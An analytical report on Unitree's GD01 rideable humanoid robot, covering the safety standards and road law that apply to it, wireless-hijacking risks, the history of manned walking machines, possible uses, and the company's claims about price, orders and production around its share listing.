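| Rules | Status | How they fit a GD01 with a rider |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482, 2014 edition | In force in June 2026, due for replacement | Cover person carriers up to 20 km/h |
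| ISO 13482, new edition | Final draft in June 2026 | No requirements for carrying people in the 2024 draft |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 | Exclude robots for riding |
| ISO roll-over standard | In force | Cover earth-moving machines of 700 kg or more |
| Chinese standards for humanoids | Proposals | Unclear whether a driven machine counts |

China is writing its own standards for humanoids. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) covers a draft plan from the industry ministry with a target date of 2028. The plan defines humanoids as AI-driven machines with a human-like form that can perform complex tasks autonomously. The GD01 has a human-like form, but it may not meet the rest of the definition because it relies on a driver's commands.

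Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the ministry proposed a mandatory standard on the ethical design of humanoids. Much of it concerns privacy and emotional dependence on robots in homes and care, which has little to do with the GD01, but it would also require every robot to carry a unique code that nobody can alter. Eight other proposals, including mandatory standards for mechanical and electrical safety, are more relevant to the GD01. The ministry is taking comments on all nine from 3 to 9 December. They are plans to write standards, so they place no duties on Unitree yet.

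### Roads and insurance

Unitree calls the GD01 a "civilian vehicle", but that label doesn't entitle an owner to take it onto a road. Hu reports that Li Hongzhi, the founder of a Beijing law firm, told Yicai that the machine is difficult to class as a motor vehicle and is suitable only for closed or special settings.

Hu doesn't give Li's legal reasoning, but the wording of China's Road Traffic Safety Law supports Li's conclusion. The law defines a motor vehicle as a wheeled vehicle, and the GD01 has no wheels. The other category, non-motor vehicles, includes bicycles, as well as electric bicycles and powered wheelchairs that stay within national limits on speed, weight and size. A half-ton robot doesn't belong there either. The authorities would have to create a category for the GD01 or grant an exemption before an owner could register it for the road.

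In the same article, Zhou Di, a senior engineer at China's science ministry, said that the GD01 differs greatly from ordinary vehicles in stability and emergency braking, and that a malfunction or an unexpected situation on the road could easily cause an accident.

The physics of walking supports his point about braking. A car braking hard slows by about 7 m/s every second. To do the same without pitching forward, a robot with its centre of mass at 1.5 m has to place its foot

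(7 ÷ 9.8) × 1.5 m ≈ 1.1 m

ahead of that centre. This is a very long stride for legs of about 1.5 m. At 1 m/s the GD01 wouldn't need to brake so hard, and could probably stop within a metre on a surface with good grip. The greater danger on a road might be to other people, who would have to avoid a machine moving at walking pace that could fall across a lane.

Zhou also said that no insurance policies designed for such a machine exist. China requires motor vehicles to carry liability insurance, so the lack of a vehicle category and the lack of a policy reinforce each other. Insurers also have no accident records to base a price on. On private land, an owner might still be able to negotiate cover for a particular show or site, perhaps on condition that spectators stay behind a barrier.

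A theme park offering rides in the GD01 might face another set of rules, because China regulates passenger rides as special equipment if they reach 2 m/s or an operating height of 2 m. Whether the GD01 would qualify depends on its undisclosed top speed and on where inspectors measured its height.

### Remote access and security

Security researchers have reported flaws in several of Unitree's smaller robots, including some that let an outsider take control of the robot wirelessly. It isn't known whether the GD01 shares the affected software. Campbell warns more generally that a hacked humanoid could bring online threats into homes and factories. Security concerns are also a reason for US bills against Chinese robots.

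Someone charged by a hijacked robot dog may be able to step aside or switch it off, but a person strapped into the GD01 can't get out of the way. A single false command to lean too far or switch off the legs could cause the 26 km/h fall, even if the attacker never steered the robot. The same command sent by accident from a second handset would be just as dangerous.

ISO's 2024 draft for service robots covers unauthorised use, robots with several control devices, and cyber security. A sensible minimum for the GD01 would be a physical switch in the cockpit that disconnects outside steering but leaves the balance controller running. The robot should also block software updates while somebody is in the seat.

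Blocking all outside access would also be risky, because a rider can faint or panic, and somebody on the ground should then be able to bring the robot down safely. A handset that can only make the robot stop and kneel would allow this while greatly limiting what an attacker could do, though even that command could injure someone standing next to the robot's knees.

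## Earlier rideable robots and the case for a person on board

Engineers have put people inside walking machines since the 1960s, so Unitree's phrase "the world's first production-ready manned mecha" is true only if qualifiers such as "production-ready" exclude those earlier machines. Reporters qualify the claim differently. Hu calls the GD01 the first mass-produced pilotable humanoid robot, while TechNode writes that it is reportedly the first mass-produced manned mech.

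Builders of rideable robots often describe their machines as world firsts. In 2012 the Japanese makers of Kuratas billed it as the first giant robot that a person could board. Hankook Mirae Technology, a South Korean company, said in 2016 that its Method-2 was the first manned robot on two legs, although one had existed at least twelve years earlier. In 2018 the Japanese developers of J-deite Ride claimed a world first for a robot that turns into a car. The table compares the GD01 with these three machines and five others.

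| Machine | Height and weight | Drive | How it moves | Price | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE walking truck, 1960s | Elephant-sized, 1.4 t | Petrol engine and hydraulics | Four legs, up to 8 km/h | Army contract | One prototype, now in a museum |
| Toyota i-foot, 2004 | 2.4 m, 200 kg | Electric | Two legs, 1.35 km/h | Not for sale | Performed at Expo 2005 |
| KAIST Hubo FX-1, by 2007 | 2.0 m, 150 kg | Electric, mains cable | Two legs, 1.25 km/h | Not for sale | Research robot |
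| Kuratas, 2012 | About 4 m, 4.5 t | Diesel and hydraulics | Four wheels, about 10 km/h | $1.35 million | Shows and a filmed robot duel |
| Method-2, 2016 | 4 m, 1.5 t | Electric, power cable | Two legs, short steps | $8.3 million planned | Still in a harness in 2018 |
| Prosthesis, 2017 | 4.0 m, about 4 t | Battery and hydraulics | Four legs | None advertised | Fairs and a Guinness record |
| J-deite Ride, 2018 | 3.7 m, 1.6 t | Electric | Two legs, 0.1 km/h, or wheels | None announced at launch | Prototype shown to theme parks |
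| Archax, 2023 | 4.5 m, 3.5 t | Electric | Four wheels, 10 km/h | $2.74 million | Five planned |
| GD01, 2026 | About 2.7 m, 500 kg with occupant | Electric | Two legs or four limbs | $650,000 | On offer since May 2026 |

### Manned

General Electric's project began with a two-legged walker 18 feet (5.5 m) tall, which GE engineer Ralph Mosher designed for the US Army to carry an operator inside. A reporter for *Popular Science* tried the controls and wrote that he had been an 18-foot robot, but GE had fastened the machine's feet to the floor, according to Black Gate's *Feet* (2019). The Army balked at the design, whose high centre of gravity made it easy to knock over. Mosher then lowered the body and added a second pair of legs.

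The walking truck copied its operator's limb movements. When the operator raised a leg, the machine raised one of its own, and when the operator moved their left forearm, the machine moved its left foreleg. Mosher (1969), in *Exploring the Potential of a Quadruped*, reported that tests had proved walking machines feasible. He believed the operator came to feel that the machine was an extension of their own arms and legs.

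Accounts differ on why the Army gave up on it. *AT-AT Boy! GE's Walking Truck From The 1960s* (Kellner and Keller, 2020), a company history, blames the sensitive hydraulic controls, which were impractical for long use in the field. Black Gate adds that driving the truck exhausted operators within fifteen minutes, that only Mosher ever mastered it, and that the driver couldn't see where the feet came down. The museum director interviewed in *Some 'Star Wars' tech inspired by the Army's experiments in mobility* (Hames, 2015) calls the truck a "hydraulic nightmare" that had to stay connected to an oil tank. It carried 500 lb (227 kg), half of what the Army had asked for. The director says better helicopters eventually made it unnecessary.

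Computers and electric motors have since solved most of these problems. By 1986 Ohio State University had a 2.7-tonne, six-legged vehicle that walked with a driver aboard while a computer coordinated the legs. But the GD01's driver would have the same trouble seeing the robot's feet.

### Walking on two legs

Researchers at Waseda University in Tokyo had a two-legged machine walking with a person on it by April 2004. Toyota announced the i-foot that December. It was an egg-shaped seat on bird-like legs, with a joystick on the right armrest, and it could climb stairs, according to AM Online (2004). The Future of Things' *Toyota i-foot Robot* gives its capacity as 60 kg, which is less than many adults weigh.

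Takagi (2007), who ran Toyota's robot division, writes that the i-foot started as a pet project of young engineers who had grown up with *Gundam*, an animated series about giant piloted robots. Even so, they thought carefully about the rider. The backward-bending knees lowered the seat almost to the ground, a rear camera checked for people behind, and Toyota tested the shell in crash simulations and physical tests. Unitree has not described comparable features or tests for the GD01.

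The best-documented forerunner is the Hubo FX-1, from the South Korean university KAIST. It has two legs with twelve joints in total, a pelvis and a cockpit, where a passenger uses a joystick to change speed and direction. In *Experimental Realization of Dynamic Walking for a Human-Riding Biped Robot*, Kim, Lee and Oh (2007) report that they thinned the aluminium frame to save weight, but it then vibrated too much for the robot to walk stably. A controller that measured and damped the vibration solved this, and the robot walked with a passenger on board.

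The FX-1 also provides a useful check on the torque estimates for the GD01. According to the robotics website sonny-dreams, its knees delivered at most 212 N·m through 100:1 gears, and it could carry 100 kg on top of its own 150 kg. Scaling this by weight and height gives

212 N·m × (500 ÷ 250) × (2.7 ÷ 1.99) ≈ 575 N·m

for the GD01, about a sixth of the 3,500 N·m obtained by scaling up the G1. The G1 has strength to spare for fast movements, whereas the FX-1 only had to walk at 1.25 km/h. An electric robot of the GD01's size that walked slowly on nearly straight legs was therefore probably possible well before 2026, at least on a mains cable, which saved the FX-1 from carrying a battery.

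KAIST's later work shows that the FX-1 walked less well when its passenger was much heavier or lighter than the weight its controller was tuned for, a problem Unitree will also have met. By 2011 the researchers had a controller that adapted to anyone up to about 100 kg.

Method-2 looks so much like the GD01 that both have drawn comparisons with *Avatar*. It also had arms, so Unitree couldn't dismiss it as essentially a seat on legs rather than a mecha, as it could the previous two robots. AFP's *Avatar-style S. Korean manned robot takes first baby steps* (2016) describes a pilot in the torso whose arm movements the machine copied with metal arms of 130 kg each. The robot was still unsteady and drew its power through a cable.

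Method-2 never got much further in public. When Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, sat in it at a company conference in 2017, steel chains held it to the ceiling, according to IBTimes UK (2017). A year later the American broadcaster CNBC filmed it shuffling forward in a harness while engineers outside controlled its legs, as Gizmodo's *The Method-2 Looks as Menacing as Ever* reports. So a giant robot has already walked with a "pilot" on board who wasn't steering it. That doesn't make it more likely that Unitree did the same, but it shows that footage of an occupied cockpit is weak evidence that the person inside is steering.

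Size probably explains much of the difference between the two machines. If engineers enlarged the empty GD01 to Method-2's height, it would weigh

425 kg × (4 ÷ 2.7)³ ≈ 1,380 kg,

close to Method-2's 1.5 tonnes. For its size, then, the GD01 isn't much lighter. But torque grows with the fourth power of height, so the larger machine's joints would need nearly five times as much. Unitree avoided a good part of Hankook Mirae's problem by building a smaller robot, and no report on the May video mentions a harness or a cable.

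Some machines that look like walkers move on wheels. Kuratas and Archax have legs that end in wheels, and the Land Walker, a Japanese machine 3.4 m tall, appears to take steps but shuffles along on wheels hidden under its feet. The GD01 has far fewer predecessors if "mecha" means only machines that walk, because that definition excludes most of the giant robots that people have been able to buy.

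### Transformable

J-deite Ride is the strongest counterexample to the claim that the GD01 is the first manned transforming robot. The Japan Times (2018) describes a two-seat humanoid that walks on two legs, turns into an electric car in about a minute, and accepts commands from the seat or by remote control. Three Japanese companies developed it for amusement parks, and it predates Unitree's announcement by eight years.

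It could barely walk, moving at 100 metres an hour, or less than 3 cm a second. Its top speed as a car, 60 km/h, was theoretical, according to Design Engineering. The developers told 6abc that they had never tested it outside the factory's cargo bay. When it later appeared at a trade fair in Florida, Park World's *Sansei unveils 4-meter tall ridable transforming Humanoid Robot* still called it a prototype.

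The GD01's change is mechanically simpler than that of J-deite Ride, which folds into a wheeled vehicle. The GD01 keeps its shape and changes only its posture, which may not count as a transformation. Still, none of the eight forerunners could switch between walking on two limbs and walking on four, so this is a real novelty if the robot can do it reliably.

Archax, from the Tokyo start-up Tsubame Industries, also has two forms, an upright "robot mode" and a lower "vehicle mode" for driving. SoraNews24 (2023) reported from the Japan Mobility Show that the pilot's seat tilts when the machine switches between them. The GD01's seat stays fixed to its torso.

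### For sale and made in series

Kuratas had a price by 2013, and Archax by 2023. According to SoraNews24, Archax cost 400 million yen, with delivery 12 to 18 months after ordering and a year of maintenance and repairs included. Tsubame planned a first batch of five, and at least one Archax has since appeared on the auction site SBX Cars. Archax is also manned and changes shape, so Unitree can't claim the first transforming mecha on the market unless it adds the word "walking".

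The field of walking machines is much smaller. Toyota's and KAIST's robots were never products, and GE built only one walking truck. Hankook Mirae told AFP that Method-2 would be ready for sale by the end of 2017 at about 10 billion won ($8.3 million), but the robot was still in its harness after that date. The companies behind J-deite Ride planned to supply amusement parks and called their machine a prototype.

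Prosthesis comes closest to a working alternative. Jonathan Tippett, a Canadian engineer, built this four-legged machine for a racing sport he hoped to found. It is 3.96 m tall and 5.1 m long, according to Guinness World Records' *Largest tetrapod exoskeleton*. An exoskeleton is a powered frame that moves with the wearer's limbs. According to CGTN's *World's first all-terrain exoskeleton mech suit* (2022), an electric motor pumps oil to eight hydraulic cylinders. The pilot's arms and legs control the machine's legs directly, without a joystick. Tippett toured it around technology fairs and festivals rather than selling copies.

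The GD01 appears to be the first walking mecha to combine arms, a seat and open sale as a finished design. Among its rivals, Kuratas costs about twice as much and Archax about four times as much. The GD01's claim to be first depends mostly on whether it is "production-ready", which in turn depends on whether Unitree can build the machine repeatedly.

Of the words used to describe the GD01, "manned" has the weakest support. Kim and colleagues documented a passenger steering a two-legged robot in 2007, but the public record on the GD01 contains no equally clear account of a person riding it as it walks, let alone driving it.

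### The rideable robots of 2025 and 2026

The GD01's newest competitors look more like horses. Kawasaki Heavy Industries showed Corleo, a four-legged machine with a saddle, at the 2025 World Expo in Osaka. In the concept, a small hydrogen engine generates electricity for the legs, and the rider steers by shifting their weight. Kawasaki's film of Corleo leaping across rocks was computer-generated, and the company presented the machine as a vision for 2050.

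The Qiji X1, a four-legged robot with a saddle and handlebars, is more modest but has been ridden in public. A performer dressed as the legendary Chinese general Guan Yu rode it among visitors at the Happy Valley theme park in Beijing. TMTPost's *无人机已经是优等生，机器人为什么还要载人* (2026), an essay in a Chinese technology publication, questions whether it is as fast as an elderly person out for a stroll.

A heavier robot horse appeared at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August, where the GD01 was also on show. Science and Technology Daily's *记者在世界机器人大会有了专属坐骑* (2026) describes it as the world's first in the tonne class. It can carry 300 kg, so "tonne-class" presumably refers to its own weight. It is intended for emergency rescue, transport on high plateaus and tourist rides. The newspaper's reporters rode it around the exhibition, which was a more convincing demonstration of riding than anything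 reported from the GD01's stand.

Toyota's Walk Me, a chair that walks on four legs, is designed to climb stairs, as the company's earlier i-foot was. Its front legs test the height of a step and pull the chair up while the rear legs push, according to Donlon. Sensors check that the user is centered in the seat before any large movement.

All four designs carry an upright rider on a four-legged robot. A horse-like robot can stand on three feet while it moves the fourth. Its seat can be lower than the GD01's, and the rider faces the direction of travel. The GD01 gives up these advantages for a human shape, which makes it look like a mecha and is useful for punching a wall or getting through a narrow gap upright.

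TMTPost warns that carrying a person is harder than a load rating suggests, because people lean, turn and brace at each step. These movements matter most in light machines. In the 500 kg GD01, a belted occupant's movements are a smaller problem for the controller than the occupant's weight.

### An off-road vehicle among robots

In September, Wang called the GD01 the off-road vehicle among robots and said its purpose was to carry out tasks in the wild, on complex terrain, according to 大河报. He also argued that large robots were an unstoppable trend, and that other companies would build them within a few years if Unitree didn't. This argument supports building a large robot but doesn't explain why it should have a seat.

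The description also fits badly with the GD01's seat, because the occupant lies face up in the four-legged mode meant for such ground. A driver could see the route only through a camera and a screen, much like an operator outside, and would be far less comfortable. A seat that turned with the torso, as Archax's does, would remove this problem, but it would add weight and need room to swing inside the cage.

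Range is another difficulty. With 100 kg of batteries, or 15 kWh, and the middle estimate of 1.4 kWh per kilometre, the GD01 could walk

15 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 11 km

on level ground, so it would have to turn back after little more than 5 km. Hills and loose ground would shorten that. A quad bike weighs less than the GD01, goes many times faster and refuels in minutes. The robot would be worth using only where the quad bike gets stuck.

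Zhou Di, the science ministry engineer, gave Hu a longer list of less rugged uses. He thought the price made everyday transport unlikely. The table sorts his suggestions by whether they require a person inside the machine.

| Suggested use | Does anyone need to ride? | Main difficulty for the GD01 |
|---|---|---|
| Theme parks, tourist sites, exhibitions | Only if the ride is the attraction | One seat, and slow boarding |
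| Film and television prop | An actor must be visible, but needn't steer | Few, if the set is flat |
| Wealthy enthusiasts and collectors | The owner will probably want to | Nowhere public to drive it |
| Emergency rescue | Perhaps the casualty | High seat, fists that can't grip |
| Surveying rough terrain | No | Drones are faster |
| Hazardous work | No | No hands, open cockpit |

Hazardous work is the strangest of the listed uses for a machine that carries a person. An open cage would not protect a worker from gas, heat or radiation at a site too dangerous to enter on foot. Hankook Mirae's version of this idea was more coherent, because the company described Method-2 as protecting the person inside. Unitree could send the GD01 in without a pilot, but the company would then have to add hands, and the seat would be unnecessary weight.

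TechNode suggests mostly the same jobs as Zhou, plus inspection and transport. Neither mentions a customer who has tried the GD01 for any of them.

### The argument for leaving the seat empty

Ordinary machines already do most of the heavy work that people imagine for the GD01. Notebookcheck cites Reddit users who point out that excavators move heavy stones, forklifts move pallets, and wheel loaders cope with rough ground. The closest competitor may be the walking excavator, a digger with wheels on adjustable legs. Forestry and construction crews use it on steep slopes, with a driver in the cab.

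The Reddit users' second objection is more basic. They ask why anyone should sit in the cage if somebody outside can steer the GD01, or if it can partly steer itself. TMTPost bases its argument on the same question. Drones never had cockpits, and many now take off, inspect a site and return by themselves while a person plans the task and handles exceptions.

The largest example is in mining. Komatsu, a Japanese maker of heavy machinery, has run its FrontRunner system of driverless trucks commercially since 2008. By October 2025 it had put more than 900 trucks into service, and they had moved over 10 billion tonnes of material, according to TMTPost. Even if all 900 had worked since 2008, each would have moved roughly 650,000 tonnes a year.

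But a mine's haul roads are very different from Wang's wilderness. TMTPost itself stresses that the trucks repeat known routes. The figures show that such work doesn't need a driver, but they are little evidence about whether a machine could find its way through a landslide without one.

Caterpillar's Cat Command is a better comparison, because digging and bulldozing change from minute to minute. An operator can control the machine by sight from up to 400 m away, or from a station several kilometres off. The work still relies on the operator's judgement, even though the cab is empty. Controlling the GD01 remotely would also remove the risk of it falling with someone inside, and free 75 kg for tools or batteries.

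### When a person has to be on board

The most persuasive reason for a robot to carry people is that they need to get somewhere. In the 1960s, the Army wanted to move men and material across ground that stopped wheeled vehicles. TMTPost argues that a rescue robot needs no driver on the way to an accident but may have to bring somebody back. It cites Hunter WOLF, a wheeled American robot that recovered simulated casualties in a 2024 military exercise, and MAUL, a Ukrainian evacuation vehicle with an armoured compartment and a 200 kg capacity. Legs could help over the last few hundred metres of rubble or ditches.

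The GD01 is poorly suited to carrying casualties. An injured person can't climb to a seat 1.6 m up, and the robot's fists can't lift anyone into it. Lying face up in the four-legged mode might suit a casualty, but rescuers would have to strap them in first, and the machine would then need to carry them smoothly. Anyone fit enough to climb the robot's leg can usually walk about as fast as the robot. A robot horse with a stretcher across its back would make more sense.

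The case for a legged machine that carries a person is stronger when that person cannot walk in daily life, a need that the i-foot and Walk Me both address. TMTPost argues that such a machine should be as easy to use as a lift, with the rider giving one instruction and not steering. If that is right, the riders who most need the machine should have a passenger seat, and a cockpit full of controls would get in their way.

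Poor radio reception is a better argument for having a driver on board. A remote operator needs pictures from the robot, and rock or concrete can block the signal. If the connection fails entirely, the robot can stop and kneel, but it can't finish the job. Delay matters less, because the GD01's balance control has to run on board anyway. With half a second's delay at 1 m/s, the robot moves half a metre before a command takes effect, whereas a car at 15 m/s would travel 7.5 m.

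At walking pace, though, the operator can often follow on foot with a handset and stay close enough for a reliable signal, or use a cable over short distances. A driver therefore needs to be on board only where radio fails, a cable would snag, and the robot can get through but a person on foot can't. Such places, like the far side of a fast stream in a deep gorge, are rare, and they are bad places for a prototype to break down with someone on board.

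Mosher's case for an operator on board rested on judgement and touch. A person notices things a camera misses, such as a faint voice under rubble or a slab that shifts slightly. Mosher also wanted the operator to feel the ground through the controls, and GE's engineers could use such controls to push a jeep aside or paw at a light bulb without breaking it. The GD01's reported joystick wouldn't convey that feeling unless Unitree added force feedback. Its software would choose the footsteps, so the driver would mainly watch, listen and decide where to go. That could still be valuable in an unfamiliar place, but a remote operator with good cameras and microphones can do much of it.

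These objections don't apply to entertainment, where inefficiency does no harm. TMTPost draws a comparison with roller coasters, which don't sell tickets by being efficient transport for commuters. The GD01's known limitations also matter least at a show, which has a flat floor, a trained crew, a charger nearby and a barrier in front of the audience. Most of the earlier rideable robots that found any public found it in entertainment.

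Toyota's experience suggests how large that public can be. According to Takagi, the i-foot and other robots performed 2,550 shows in 180 days at Expo 2005, or about fourteen a day. Toyota (2004) had planned for roughly 800 spectators per show, with a single i-foot on stage, which comes to about two million seats in total.

Selling rides would be much slower. If each visitor spent five minutes riding and another five climbing in, belting up and getting out, one GD01 could take six people an hour, or 48 in an eight-hour day. A park could raise that number with a boarding platform, since the high seat accounts for most of the time spent getting in and out. The park would also have to decide how much control to give the rider. Spectators can enjoy a show whether or not the person in the cage is steering, and a film director can keep the operator off camera, but customers who have paid to drive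 the robot will expect to control it.

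## Price, orders and the claim of series production

Unitree has offered the GD01 for sale since 12 May 2026. In late September, staff at a trade fair in Hangzhou said that Unitree had not sold any. Between those dates, the company reported orders and raised about 6.1 billion yuan by selling shares.

### The prices

The Chinese announcement gives a starting price of 3.9 million yuan. CnTechPost converts this to $574,090, at 6.7934 yuan to the dollar. The English announcement gives $650,000, and at the same rate that is

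650,000 × 6.7934 ≈ 4.42 million yuan,

about 13% more than the Chinese price. The two figures would agree only at exactly 6 yuan to the dollar. Cheng prints them together as a single price. Neither the announcements nor the press coverage gives a reason for the difference. A buyer abroad should expect the higher figure, because Unitree chose it for its English post, while $574,000 is only a journalist's conversion of the price in China.

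In July, *千萬台幣才能買！宇樹3米載人變形機甲首亮相 「格鬥機器人」秀拳腳* (任, 2026) reported from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that the provisional price was 3.99 million yuan, which is 90,000 yuan, or 2.3%, above the launch price. By September, 东方财富网 and 大河报 were again giving 3.9 million, so this one report is weak evidence that Unitree raised the price. The word "provisional" suggests that the company had not settled the price two months after announcing it.

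A starting price also implies that some versions cost more. Unitree has not published a list of versions or extras, so it is unclear what the basic machine includes.

The GD01 is expensive next to Unitree's other robots, but less so by weight. Shanghai University agreed in a purchase contract to pay Unitree 241,000 yuan for each of five top-version G1s and 669,000 yuan for each of two larger H1-2 humanoids. Six lines of the contract cover 13 robots for a total of 3.7 million yuan, less than the price of one GD01. That version of the G1 weighs 35 kg and costs about 6,900 yuan per kilogram, while the GD01 weighs 425 kg without its occupant and costs about 9,200 yuan per kilogram. The difference is about a third, which isn't excessive for a machine whose largest parts Unitree can't yet make in the thousands.

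Sun Shiqian, an artist who builds large robot installations, told Wu and Zhang that the price was not high given how much pioneering development the machine involved. Sun also said that Unitree's arrival would make investors take the field more seriously. Sun has a stake in the matter, having exhibited two mechas made from cars.

A few sales at this price might pay for the development. In its draft prospectus, Unitree reports a gross margin of 60% for 2025, meaning that 60% of revenue was left after the cost of making the goods. At that margin, each GD01 would earn about 2.3 million yuan more than it cost to make. If 40 engineers worked on it for a year at 500,000 yuan each, the development would have cost 20 million yuan, which nine sales would cover. The GD01's actual margin is probably lower, because parts cost more when bought in small numbers.

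### What each claim would require

A design is production-ready once its maker has settled it and has the parts, tools and procedures to build it. Series production begins when a factory makes repeated copies of that fixed design, even in small numbers. Five units of Archax, the Japanese wheeled robot, would count if they were identical copies rather than prototypes that each differed from the last.

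| Claim | Evidence that would establish it | Public evidence for the GD01 |
|---|---|---|
| Production-ready | Final specification, test results, production tooling | Unitree's own description |
| Mass-produced | Output figures, serial numbers, several identical machines in one place | Unitree's description in Chinese |
| Ordered | A contract or deposit, and the number of machines | Wang's statement, with no number or buyer |
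| Delivered | A named buyer, or a GD01 in a customer's hands | None |

Unitree's smaller robots show why production and delivery need separate evidence. According to 吴 and 张, the company built more than 6,500 humanoids in 2025 and shipped more than 5,500. Roughly a thousand robots were therefore built but didn't reach a customer that year, even though nobody disputes that Unitree mass-produces its humanoids.

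Press reports differ in whether they attribute these claims to Unitree. Caixin's *Unitree Unveils ‘World’s First’ Production-Ready Mecha* (2026) presents "production-ready" as the company's claim, and Campbell writes that Unitree "bills" the robot as mass-produced. 东方财富网 called it mass-produced without attribution in a September report from the same fair where staff said that Unitree had sold none.

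The public record doesn't show that more than one GD01 exists. A single machine could have appeared in the May video, been photographed for TIME in June and been exhibited in Shanghai, Beijing and Hangzhou from July to September. 任 adds the designation "GD-0001" after the name, which looks like the serial number of a first unit but may just be a longer form of the model name. Unitree could easily have built several more without showing them, and a photograph of two together would be better evidence of production than the company's slogans.

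### From the launch to December

The day after the launch, Wang told Xinhua that customers had placed orders on the first day and that Unitree was still developing and improving the machine. Xinhua's English report, *Unitree Secures Orders After Sensational Debut of Manned Mecha* (2026), quoted from a written reply by Wang. 吴 and 张 repeated both points in nearly the same words as the Chinese report. These accounts probably come from one set of comments by Wang, who did not say how many orders there were, name any customers or give a delivery date.

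The remark about development weakens the description "production-ready", because a factory can't repeat a design that engineers are still changing in important ways. It doesn't refute the description, since carmakers also keep improving models they already sell, and Wang didn't say whether the remaining work concerned minor details or major parts such as the legs.

The bicycle-tyre padding that heise online noticed in May fits a prototype better than a production model, since a manufacturer building many copies would normally use a moulded part. However, Unitree could have filmed a prototype while preparing a more finished version for production. heise online also considered the release date unclear.

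The GD01 wasn't on Unitree's website in May, so it isn't clear how anyone ordered one on the first day. According to CnTechPost, Unitree had opened its first directly run shop, in central Beijing, at the end of April, and was selling cheaper humanoids abroad through the online marketplace AliExpress. A customer spending 3.9 million yuan would more likely have contacted the company directly.

吴 and 张 wrote on 18 May that the GD01 was already having an impact in tourism, specialised work and scientific research, but they named no site or user. The machine had launched six days earlier and was still in development, so they can hardly have meant more than trials or plans. Industry experts who spoke to Xinhua were more cautious and called for more performance figures.

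The GD01 was shown at exhibitions in July and August, but the coverage reported no buyers. At a fair in Hangzhou from 23 to 27 September, staff said that many people had asked about the price but that Unitree had not yet sold a single machine, according to 大河报. The newspaper took the remark from other media and didn't name the staff, but people paid to promote the robot had no obvious reason to invent a lack of sales.

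No sale, delivery or revised model seems to have been reported between October and early December. Unitree had opportunities to announce one, including a conference for its business partners on 22 October. Wang told the conference that total production of the G1 was about 10,000 to 20,000 and called it the world's best-selling humanoid, according to IT之家's *王兴兴：宇树 G1 已累计生产下线约 1-2 万台，是全球最畅销的人形机器人* (2026). Unitree would have good reason to publicise its first delivery, given how much attention the launch received, though private buyers may prefer not to be named and a machine could be delivered without publicity.

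### How there could be orders but no sales

Wang's statement in May and the staff's in September don't necessarily contradict each other. An order can be a signed contract with a deposit, a reservation that the customer can cancel, or just a promise to buy. Many people would say a company has sold a machine only when the customer has paid for it and taken it away. Similarly, accountants treat a deposit as money owed to the customer and count the price as revenue only when the company hands over the goods.

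The first orders came so quickly that they were probably reservations rather than finished contracts. Unless Unitree had approached buyers privately beforehand, a customer on 12 May could learn only the weight, the price and what a one-minute film showed. Public institutions could hardly have bought that quickly. Shanghai University's contract follows China's government procurement law and sets out the models, quantities and unit prices. A wealthy enthusiast or a private company could have paid a deposit the same day.

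Customers may also have withdrawn after learning more about delivery times, insurance or what the cockpit could do. Or the staff in Hangzhou may have meant only that nobody had bought a GD01 at the fair, although 大河报's "not yet" reads more naturally as a statement about sales in general. The staff may also not have known about every contract.

A less charitable explanation is that Wang counted serious enquiries as orders. Unitree was applying to list its shares when he made the statement, so signs of demand were useful. A false statement would also have been risky then, but his gave no number and named no customer, which makes it hard to check.

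The simplest explanation is that a few customers reserved a machine that Unitree had not finished developing, and that the company had delivered none by September. This fits Wang's remark about continuing development. If so, the first-day orders are weak evidence of firm demand, because a customer who can cancel has risked almost nothing.

Unitree sometimes publishes order numbers. In November it told the Chinese newspaper Global Times that a new robot dog had secured an order for 1,000 units on its launch day, according to Global Times' *Unitree’s first consumer-grade robotic dog priced at 43,900 yuan* (2026). At the list price, that order was worth 43.9 million yuan, about the price of 11 GD01s. Unitree's Chinese rival UBTECH reported 11,000 orders for a humanoid before delivering any, according to the headline of TechNode's *UBTECH unveils consumer humanoid robot U1* (2026). Unitree has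 not published a number for the GD01, which suggests that there were few orders, though even three would have been worth 11.7 million yuan.

Unless Unitree lists the GD01 separately, its accounts won't show whether it has sold a handful of the machines or none. The company's revenue was 1.699 billion yuan in 2025. One GD01 would add about 0.2% to that, and 22 would add about 5%.

### Thousands of small humanoids

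Unitree already mass-produces robots. By 12 August 2026 it had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). In June it announced that the G1 alone had passed 11,000 units. It shipped 5,900 humanoids in the first half of the year, about 33 a day and 31% of the world total.

When Unitree has a product in series production, as with these robots, it announces how many units it has built, and customers show the product in use. The company has given no production figure for the GD01.

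Some of this experience carries over to a larger machine. Unitree can use the same chip and sensor suppliers, the same motor-winding methods and much of the same software. But it can't reuse the G1's leg actuators, which are far too weak, and it has to build and test a cage that no other Unitree robot has. A workshop could assemble a dozen GD01s a year largely by hand. At that volume, weld quality and fall-test results would matter more than production speed.

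The GD01's higher price makes even small sales volumes worthwhile. Unitree earned 868 million yuan from humanoids in 2025, according to *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至* (张, 2026). That is about 158,000 yuan for each of 5,500 robots, so one GD01 would bring in as much as 25 average humanoids. Selling 20 a year would bring in 78 million yuan, a respectable sideline but less than a tenth of 2025 humanoid revenue.

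Unitree's expansion plans focus on its smaller robots. Gasgoo reports that the company wants to finish a new factory within two years, with an annual capacity of 75,000 humanoids and 115,000 four-legged robots. The plan includes no separate capacity for mechas. In August, TechNode wrote that the GD01 might never become the best-selling robot.

### The share listing

Unitree launched the GD01 on 12 May, while it was applying to list on the STAR Market, the technology section of the Shanghai Stock Exchange. The exchange had accepted the application on 20 March, when Unitree was seeking to raise 4.202 billion yuan, according to Gasgoo. The application passed the exchange's review on 1 June.

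Investors could subscribe from 10 August. Unitree offered about 40.45 million new shares at 150.80 yuan each, a tenth of the company after the offering, as China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports. The offering therefore raised

40.45 million × 150.80 yuan ≈ 6.10 billion yuan

before costs and valued the whole company at about 61 billion yuan, roughly $9 billion. To take in 6.10 billion yuan from the GD01, Unitree would have to sell more than 1,500 of them at the starting price.

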